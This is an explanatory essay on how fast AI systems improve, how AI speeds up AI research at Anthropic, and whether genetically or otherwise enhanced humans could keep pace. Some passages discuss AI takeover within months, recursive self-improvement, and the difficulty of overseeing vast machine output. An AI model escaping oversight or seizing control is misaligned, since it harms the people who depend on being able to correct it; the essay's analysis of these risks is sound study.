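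The human-AI pairs did better on tasks where people created something than on tasks where they chose between options, though far fewer experiments tested creative tasks. All the experiments were published between 2020 and the middle of 2023, so most tested systems much weaker than today's, often ones that gave only a single recommendation.

Newer tools can change the result quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025 that 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on their own projects when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In February 2026, after repeating the experiment with newer tools, METR reported that programmers from the original group now seemed to take about 18 per cent less time with AI, though the range of uncertainty included no effect. Some programmers had refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, because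 they did not want to work without AI, so the experiment probably missed some of the work on which AI helped most.

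## How do machines become more capable, and which of their methods are closed to brains?

Within about a year, the programmers in METR's experiments went from losing time with AI to apparently saving it. The models they used had changed over that time, while their brains hardly had. Developers make models more capable by training them with more computing power, finding better algorithms, letting them learn by trial and error, giving them longer to work on each answer, and running many copies together. The human counterparts are study, better teaching, practice, deliberation and teamwork. These reach their limits much sooner because nobody can enlarge an adult brain, speed it up or copy it.

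### Five ways to improve a model

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, it predicts the next token of a text (a word or part of one), and software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely next time. The number of arithmetic operations this takes, known as training compute, is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. With 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, $C$ is about 6 × 10²⁴. More compute brings better predictions, but with steeply diminishing returns. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI found that the average prediction error was roughly proportional to $C^{-0.05}$. On that formula, ten times the compute lowers the error by only 11 per cent, and halving it takes a million times as much. Small improvements in prediction can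 still matter a lot, because predicting the last line of a proof requires getting the mathematics right.

Better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, has fallen by a factor of about three each year, mostly through many small changes. Developers can build a better algorithm into every later model, whereas teachers have to apply a better teaching method again with each pupil.

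In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A model that solves a hard problem in only 5 of 100 attempts can learn from those 5. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and less well for tasks like writing a good eulogy. People also learn from practice, but the brain-training trials found that they mostly get better at what they practised.

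Models can also do more computation while answering. They write out long chains of working, try several approaches and look for mistakes. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and a reliable check can pick out a correct answer, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If attempts were independent, a model that is right 10 per cent of the time would succeed at least once in 22 attempts about 90 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a model that misreads the question every time gains nothing from repetition. A person can also try again, but has to make the attempts one after another and eventually gets tired.

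Finally, many copies of a model can divide up a large job. Genewein and colleagues mention a project that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Human teams also divide up work, but they take time to recruit and train. Copies, however, tend to share the same blind spots.

### Tenfold growth in effective compute

Genewein and colleagues combine computing power and algorithms in a single measure, effective compute. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, developers spend about 2.5 times as many dollars, and better algorithms make each unit of compute go about three times as far. Multiplying these gives

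$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

which they round down to ten. The first two factors alone give 3.75, close to the fourfold annual growth they report for the largest training runs.

Tenfold growth for a decade would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. The uncertainty compounds just as quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year, and they accept that spending may not keep growing at its recent rate. It can't do so for long. At 2.5 times a year, an annual budget of $100 billion would reach about $950 trillion after ten years, roughly eight times the output of the world economy. The table shows how much these assumptions matter:

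| Assumption | Growth in one year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 times | 1,800 times | 3.4 million times |
| All three trends continue | 11.25 times | 180,000 times | 32 billion times |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 22.5 times | 5.8 million times | 33 trillion times |

Even in the top row, AI would become far cheaper to use. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if costs fell fourfold a year, a task that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. But capability does not grow in proportion to effective compute. On Kaplan's formula, a million times as much effective compute would only halve the prediction error.

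### Six advantages of being digital

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that increase as computers improve, two of which concern speed. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds, while a person needs about seven hours to read a 100,000-word novel. People can skim, but they miss things, and their output is also slow. Machines could also think much faster than people. According to AISafety.info, an online introduction to AI safety, signals can travel millions of times faster in a computer than in a brain. If engineers could supply a million times the computing power per second, a machine could do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. People can come closest to this by practising a skill until it is automatic, but that speeds up only that skill. Neither kind of speed would make a year-long experiment finish sooner.

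Digital systems can also have far more memory. Most people can hold only a handful of unfamiliar items in mind at once. Some models can work with the text of several novels, though they often become less accurate as the text gets longer. Notes and books give people almost unlimited storage, but a reader can bring only a little of it back to mind at a time.

Engineers can move an AI system to a faster or more efficient computer. Surgeons can replace a heart or a hip, but a person's memories and skills depend on the particular connections in their brain, and nobody knows how to transfer those to another brain. A person who wants a better brain can only repair or add to the one they have.

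Exact copying may be machines' most important advantage. An identical twin shares someone's genes but none of their memories, and training a new surgeon takes more than a decade however many surgeons already exist. Copying a trained model takes only as long as copying a file. Running the model also takes less compute per token than training it, about $2N$ operations to produce a token compared with $6N$ to learn from one, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The compute used to train a model on 10 trillion tokens could therefore produce 30 trillion tokens. If each copy produced a million tokens a day, that would run 300,000 copies for 100 days.

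Copies can also share what they learn. If a thousand identical copies each practise a different task, developers can average the resulting parameter changes and apply the average to every copy. People share knowledge through speech and writing, which lose much of the detail, and each student has to learn the material individually. Sharing has limits for machines too. Genewein and colleagues note that a record of someone else's experience may not contain enough information to learn how to make decisions. For instance, a recording of a skilled driver may never show how to recover from a skid.

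### What brains do better

A brain runs on about 20 watts. A single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can draw 700 watts, and a data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. A chip could still use less energy than a brain on a given task if it finished much faster. If an H100 did in one minute what took a person an hour, it would use about 12 watt-hours, compared with 20 for the person's brain. Still, evolution produced a very economical design, and Genewein and colleagues accept that analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital.

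People also learn from much less text than models do. Someone who read for eight hours a day for fifty years would read about 2 billion words, and 10 trillion tokens is more than 3,000 times that. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because people also learn from everything they see and touch. But models also seem weak at learning from their own experience. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test of whether models improve by repeatedly playing a complex board game, and reported that they struggled.

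Their abilities are also uneven. In late November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In the same newsletter, Mowshowitz called AI models "remarkably bad" at writing. Such a wide gap between two abilities would be unusual in a person.

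The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people benefit from their limited ability to communicate, because it forces them to form deep models of the world and of each other. They can process far more information than they can exchange, so to cooperate they have to work out what matters, guess what others already know, and compress a situation into a few words. A machine that can send and receive everything in full may not need such abstractions, and so may never develop them or may develop quite different ones. Genewein and colleagues reply that models seem to pick up human abstractions from human writing, though the researchers are unsure whether this is enough.

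Lawrence's argument is less persuasive for language models than for computers in general, because training imposes a limit of its own. Ten trillion tokens take up roughly 40 terabytes, and 100 billion parameters about 200 gigabytes. The model has only a two-hundredth of the space it would need to memorise the text, so to predict well it has to learn patterns that cover many cases. This also favours abstraction, though not necessarily the kind that people use to understand each other.

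### Measuring progress

Researchers track AI progress with several measures, and each shows rapid gains:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | About 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 142.7 (o1, December 2024) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

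METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to a model. If a task takes a person time $t$, the model's chance of success is approximately

$$P = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls on longer tasks. The time horizon $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which is about 17-fold growth a year. A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR Time Horizons*, put the rate at tenfold, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported a doubling about every four months, or eightfold growth a year.

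A model with a 16-hour horizon would fail half the time on tasks that take people 16 hours, so a manager could not count on it to work alone for two working days. If $\beta$ is 1, it would be 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to four hours. The tasks have also become too easy. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February progress report, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

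The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests. It estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model, much as psychologists do with test questions and people, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. Its analysis of the leading models shows a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. But the estimates are imprecise. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154 has an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to about half a year's progress. Like the IQ scale, the index has no natural zero.

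ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games with no instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and people can solve all of the games. A model plays through a harness, software that passes it each screen and returns its moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with another that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Only results from the same harness show how much the models themselves have improved.

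Mowshowitz reports that in November OpenAI published how well its successive models predict text after their initial training, and proposed using this measure to monitor the industry's pace. Better prediction doesn't translate directly into better work, but unlike a score on a set of games, this measure will not soon reach 100 per cent.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI models now write much of the code used to build their successors. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. That doesn't make research eight times faster. If coding took a fraction $f$ of the time in a project and becomes $s$ times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

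$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If coding takes half the time ($f = 1/2$) and becomes 8 times faster ($s = 8$), the work as a whole becomes 1.8 times faster, and it could never become more than twice as fast even if coding took no time. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to estimate what Anthropic's figure, an eightfold rise in code output, implies for research. One reader noted that if coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, and each took half the time, code output could at most double. Since it rose eightfold, engineers probably now write a lot of code that would once not have been worth the effort, such as quick tests of unpromising ideas.

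Employees' own estimates are even higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. In May, METR (2026) warned that survey respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, and the programmers in its first experiment had misjudged their own speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim would mean AI helped the company as much as having its technical staff do everything, including thinking and holding meetings, four times as fast.

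The pace of the models' improvement is better evidence. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said that its models had not reached this threshold, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, and in September it reported no sustained doubling of its pace. It also reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

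METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and reached a different conclusion. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate was 1.9 times as high. Anthropic's own recent estimate was 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

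METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez says they cannot explain why it has lasted.

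These findings deserve some weight, because METR took no payment and saw data that outsiders almost never see. They are still hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The index also favours tasks that are easy to verify, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses of the scores gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. A company can speed up by catching up with its rivals, so a doubling of Anthropic's pace would not mean that the whole field's pace had doubled.

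Anthropic has since changed its position. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing on 2 November that it might be approaching the threshold, and in an update on 10 November that the threshold should be treated as reached (Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*). People still direct the research. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, and OpenAI aims to have an AI system that can do research itself by March 2028.

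### What could slow progress

Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to slow some of today's trends, though they don't know when or by how much. Their main concern is diminishing returns. Suppose each equal step in capability requires ten times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each step takes a year, but if spending stops rising and growth falls to 4.5-fold, each step takes about 18 months. Research itself may also get harder as scientists use up the easier discoveries, so progress might not speed up even if AI does more and more of the work.

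High-quality text to train on may run out. Genewein and colleagues think developers could overcome this fairly smoothly by training models on data they generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world. More capable models may need so much extra compute to run that it cancels out the savings from better algorithms. Companies also have to pay for data centres and find enough electricity for them. Lawrence fears that a lack of the right abstractions could be another barrier. The current approach might also reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

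*METR Time Horizons* identifies a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. Laboratories recently moved a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning. A laboratory that raises this share from 1 per cent to 50 per cent gets fifty times as much compute for reinforcement learning without buying more chips, but it can't repeat that increase. The post therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's findings at Anthropic don't fit that prediction so far. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, though it changed its mind about several of these during the investigation and was not confident in its conclusion.

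Companies can also choose to slow down. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). He said current AI could not yet build its own successor unaided but might be able to soon. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help with research on later ones, except for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so a delay at one company need not slow the others.

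## Could enhanced humans keep pace with machines?

If AI keeps improving at close to its recent pace, enhanced humans probably could not keep up. AI companies release new models every few months, while a child born with unusually favourable genes needs about 25 years to become a researcher. People would have a chance only if AI progress slowed sharply, or if someone found a way to make adults much more intelligent. But a person can check a machine's work, or earn a living alongside it, without being as intelligent.

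### The intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first such machine by 2000 and thought that human survival depended on building it soon. He also thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

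The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into a formal argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
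3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each step assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. A war or a ban could stop them, but he thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines will choose not to continue.

One of his reasons for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should eventually be able to produce it deliberately. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI, because some methods are easier to improve than others. The third relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

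A great deal depends on this thesis. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more capable than the last, 49 generations will multiply ability by more than 100. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the total never gets much above 21 per cent:

$$1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times \dots \approx 1.21$$

Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind. His percentages also need a scale with a true zero, which IQ lacks. He replies that the argument works for any ability that helps its owner create systems with more of it, such as programming. This leaves open which other abilities would grow too, and he suggests that wisdom might not keep up with calculation.

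### Which methods can feed their own improvement?

Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human intelligence, but he says it isn't obviously extendible. He allows that genetic engineering might change this.

An intelligence explosion also requires the improved minds to help make the next improvement. Iterated embryo selection, if it worked, could run through ten rounds in five years, but the embryos could not help with the research, so the scientists choosing among them would be no more intelligent in the tenth round than in the first.

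| Method | Can people keep improving it? | Can those it improves help with the next round? | Rough length of a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Yes, but gains seem to shrink at later stages | Yes, as teachers and researchers | 20 to 25 years |
| Genetic selection or editing | Probably, for some time | Yes, after growing up | 25 years or more |
| Implants | Unknown | Yes, if an implant ever raised general ability | Several years |
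| AI software | Yes, so far | Yes, under human direction | Months |

Implants are the most interesting human case because an engineer whose brain was improved by one could start work on the next version straight away. So far, though, implants have produced no gain to build on.

Chalmers thinks enhanced people might find further enhancements and start an intelligence explosion of their own. He expects it to run into limits, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's layout may restrict what it can do. So he suspects that enhancement that keeps a biological core would be "at best a first stage". After that, engineers would either replace the brain or design something new, and the result would no longer be a human in the same body.

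The length of each round of improvement matters more than the size of the gain. If software became 10 per cent more capable every six months, it would take about 25 years to become 100 times as capable. Humans who gained 10 per cent every generation, with 25 years to a generation, would take more than 1,200 years. Even if they gained 50 per cent every generation, they would need about 300 years.

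### A child conceived in 2027

A child conceived early in 2027 would turn 18 in 2045 and, after a degree and a doctorate, begin research around 2052. A prodigy might start several years sooner, but most researchers also need time to learn what is worth working on.

This child would not be substantially enhanced, because embryo selection realistically adds only 2 or 3 IQ points. Visscher and his colleagues thought that editing tens or hundreds of variants might become possible in about 30 years. If the first child edited for much higher intelligence were conceived in 2055, that person would begin research around 2080. If they then spent ten years improving the method, the next generation would start work in about 2115.

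### When forecasters expect capable machines

In April, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, in which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead gave median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an "automated coder", a system that could do all the programming at a leading AI company. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a much later date for AGI. Its median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050.

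These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. The institute's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a system that programs brilliantly could fall well short of that. Still, the institute's forecast is surprisingly favourable to human enhancement. Half of 80 per cent is 40 per cent, so the child of 2027 would have a better than even chance of starting research before AGI arrived. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

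Newer forecasts give shorter timelines. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic's faster progress, AI Futures moved its dates earlier again. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he was more cautious than AI Futures. He thought there was a somewhat less than even chance that AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027, but he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

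Such dates have moved in both directions. AI Futures' original scenario, published in April 2025, had AI automating its own development in 2027. By December the group thought progress was slower than that, and its model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Four months later it was moving its dates earlier. No particular year is reliable, but even 2034 is 18 years before the child born in 2027 would begin research.

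Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that experts disagree about AI's future mainly because they hold different beliefs about how technology changes over long periods, and that technical knowledge cannot settle this disagreement. They give the example of the historian Henry Adams, who predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

### Cyborg horses

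In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses. Engineers could in principle build a part-mechanical horse that keeps up with a racing car. But they couldn't have done it with the technology of 1908, when Ford introduced the Model T, even with a twenty-year head start. Cars were much easier to build, so they came first.

The analogy illustrates how a technology can be possible and still arrive too late to compete, but whether human enhancement is such a technology depends on how fast people and machines can improve. The evidence that genetic methods would arrive too late is strong, because nobody knows how to shorten childhood. The comparison is less certain for methods that enhance adults, because one that worked could spread within years.

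People can also restrict AI, whereas horses had no say in whether anyone built cars. And horses did not lose their work at once. The number of horses and mules on American farms kept rising for several years after 1908, to about 26 million, before falling to about 3 million by 1960. Humans might likewise remain useful for some time after machines overtake them, though the later fall in horse numbers suggests that this may not last.

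### Will machines keep accelerating?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that an intelligence explosion would follow. He thinks the claim that explosive growth will be sustained needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth usually levels off. For example, a 1960 model of world population assumed that growth would keep accelerating and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion.

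Thorstad expects research on AI to slow down partly because good ideas become harder to find. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. A single process that is hard to speed up, such as building a chip factory, can also delay everything else. Chips are close to physical limits too, since the transistors in the best ones are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Performance also grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement.

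Thorstad also disputes Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers points out that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person produced nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but could not have designed a computer.

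Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that growth will continue through many rounds. But ideas can get harder to find without progress slowing if the number of researchers grows fast enough. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going for decades by adding researchers, although each researcher's contribution fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. AI companies could add researchers by copying software.

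A simple model shows when this would be enough. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that each doubling of the total research done so far makes the software $2^r$ times as efficient. More efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers. Each doubling of research then takes

$$2^{1-r}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r$ is 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If $r$ is 0.8, each takes 15 per cent longer, and progress slows. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, whose paper is the subject of *Rebooting the Singularity*, cite a 90 per cent interval for $r$ of 0.82 to 2.42 for one class of algorithms, which allows either outcome. One reader objected that a company staffed by copies of a single engineer would share all her blind spots, so twice as many copies might do less than twice as much useful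 research.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend a weaker hypothesis with less extreme growth, which they consider nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly finds the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but takes seriously the possibility of dangerous changes within a short time. Even if only the weaker hypothesis is true, machines that improved steadily for 25 years would probably outpace enhanced humans without an intelligence explosion.

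Genewein and colleagues note that growth in nature usually follows an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows when AI's curve will flatten. If it flattened soon and stayed flat for a long time, people with an extra 30 IQ points might do very well at whatever machines still did badly. They would still have plenty of competition, because today's AI would keep getting cheaper even if the best models stopped improving.

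### Buying time

Governments could also agree to pause AI development. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, so international restrictions on a dangerous technology can last for decades. A pause that began in 2027 would have to last 25 years for even the first children born from selected embryos to grow up, and more than 50 years for children whose genomes might be heavily edited.

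It would have to cover research as well as large training runs. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after 25 years developers would need about 850 billion times less computing power to get the same result, so limits on chips alone would achieve very little. Brain research could also cause trouble. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that if scientists began to decode how the brain stores thoughts, AI researchers might use half-understood findings before biologists could finish their work.

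AI might instead speed up the biological research. It could help identify the variants that affect intelligence, or find out how to make healthy eggs from stem cells. Even if it perfected embryo editing in 2030, the first children born from edited embryos would not begin research until about 2055. Adults could benefit much sooner, but an AI system able to work out how to improve an adult brain would probably also be good at other research, including AI research. This approach therefore works best if developers can build systems that excel at biology and then refrain from building more general ones.

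In his essay for Nautilus, Hsu predicts that people and machines will advance together. He expects smarter people to invent better methods of machine learning, which will help geneticists find useful variants and so produce still smarter people. He concedes that machines are easier to modify, but thinks ethics will slow their development once they reach the human level, because rebooting a sentient being with memories is a more serious act than rebooting an operating system.

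This feedback already exists in a modest form, since geneticists use machine learning to build polygenic scores. But machines can be improved in months, while enhanced children would have to grow up first, so machines could go through dozens of versions before the enhanced humans contributed anything. Hsu himself calls enhanced humans the drivers of change over the next century, "but perhaps eventually surpassed".

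### Matching, overseeing or working beside machines

How much enhancement people would need to keep pace depends on how capable the machines are. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system as capable as the median human, so many people could match it without enhancement. No one has worked out what IQ would match superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people could never catch up with it. If an implant let someone control ten computers by thought, an AI system could control a million, and do it ten thousand times faster.

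Overseeing machines may require less intelligence than matching them. Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those factors takes longer. There is no such shortcut for judging whether an economic policy is wise or whether a long program hides a flaw. Hsu suspects that the inner workings of complex machines may be incomprehensible, at least to today's humans. Nobody has shown that Benson-Tilsen's target of 7 standard deviations above the mean would be enough to make AI safe, or that 4 would not be.

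Greater intelligence also doesn't solve the problem of how much text machines can produce. A person who reads 240 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 115,000 words. If one copy of a model writes a million tokens a day, or roughly 750,000 words, checking all of it would take six or seven full-time readers. Checking the output of 300,000 copies would take about two million readers. More intelligent overseers would still have to rely on samples, or use other machines to select what to check.

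No one seems to have proposed how much enhancement people would need to remain useful. Economists point out that people can find work even beside machines that are better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce either 100 designs or 10 reports, while a person can produce one of either. The machine gives up 10 designs for each report it writes, while the person gives up only one, so it makes sense for the person to write the reports. But if anyone can rent the machine for £1 an hour, a report costs 10p, and the person can't earn more than 10p an hour by writing them. Enhancement that doubled the person's speed would raise that limit to 20p.

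Some work may escape this competition because customers want a human to do it. Computers have played better chess than any person for about two decades, yet fans still follow the human world championship.

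## Should people be made more intelligent, and before machines are?

Some of the people most worried about AI accept that enhanced humans would lose a race against it. They want governments to stop the race and scientists to then produce people intelligent enough to make AI safe. The plan relies on claims about enhanced people that nobody can yet test. It also revives an older philosophical dispute about whether anyone should try to raise human intelligence.

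### The case for enhancing people first

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the plan in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another part of their online supplement. They believe that alignment, making an AI system's aims match what people intend, is possible but far too hard for today's researchers. They argue against handing the problem to AI, as some researchers hope to do, because an AI clever enough to solve it would already be dangerous and nobody could tell whether its solution was sound. They would rather rely on cleverer humans, whom they consider "pre-aligned" because such humans share most people's basic social motives.

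Yudkowsky and Soares mainly criticize today's researchers for being overconfident. Alchemists sincerely believed that they could turn lead into gold, and their mistake did little harm, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a similar mistake about superintelligence would kill everyone. They hope that people one or two steps more intelligent than Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would know when they had really solved a problem.

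A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a fraction $p$ of proposed solutions would work. Reviewers approve all of those, but also approve a fraction $f$ of the bad ones. The chance that an approved solution works is then

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

If one proposal in a hundred would work and reviewers wrongly approve 5 per cent of the rest, an approved proposal has a 17 per cent chance of working. If they wrongly approve 0.1 per cent of the rest, the chance is 91 per cent.

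Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, gives other reasons. (HIA is human intelligence amplification, and an X-risk, or existential risk, is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) He thinks extra brainpower should favour good outcomes because they are harder to achieve than bad ones. Helping a patient through surgery, for example, takes much more knowledge than just cutting the patient open. He also expects that people would feel less need to risk building AGI if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases.

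Yudkowsky and Soares do not want human enhancement to happen alongside AI development. They think governments would first have to shut down the leading AI companies, because even greatly enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not succeed during an arms race. They call it "very uncertain" whether the plan would work, and present it as the most promising of several options that deserve investment.

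Lawfare points out that we don't yet know how hard alignment is. Enhancement would be decisive only if the problem is too hard for ordinary researchers with plenty of time, but not too hard for somewhat cleverer people. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* describes the plan as waiting indefinitely for unrelated breakthroughs. That is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky and Soares want to fund the breakthroughs, but a pause would still have to last for decades. Governments able to enforce such a pause would already have removed the immediate danger, so enhancement would mainly give them a way to end the pause.

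### Better judgement and the same motives?

Very able people can be badly wrong. Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy, and von Neumann favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* observes that about 11 million people should have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them work on the danger from AI. This is weak evidence of poor judgement, because some may have considered the danger and disagreed about it. Research on bias also suggests that intelligence does little to make people fair to opposing views. Anyone who hopes that enhancement will produce much better judgement is relying on people unlike any who have been studied.

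Benson-Tilsen expects more intelligent AI researchers to realize that they are building something lethal, and to stop. But people who understand a danger may still carry on if they expect their rivals to do so. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies went on building more powerful systems.

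The claim about motives is more plausible, at least for moderate gains. Enhanced people would have human brains and emotions, and people who already have IQs of 160 have no obviously alien aims. But ordinary human motives include greed and ambition. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry. They think the risk is manageable if the enhanced people are visibly altruistic beforehand, gain intelligence slowly, and work in a well-designed institution.

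Those safeguards suit adults, whose character others can judge before enhancing them, but the methods most likely to produce large gains work on embryos, whose altruism nobody can assess. Choosing a small team also concentrates power. Benson-Tilsen assumes instead that enhancement would be open to everyone, partly because he thinks restricting it would be unfair and hard to enforce. Wide access would help the majority restrain a dangerous minority, but nobody would control who becomes more intelligent or what they do with it.

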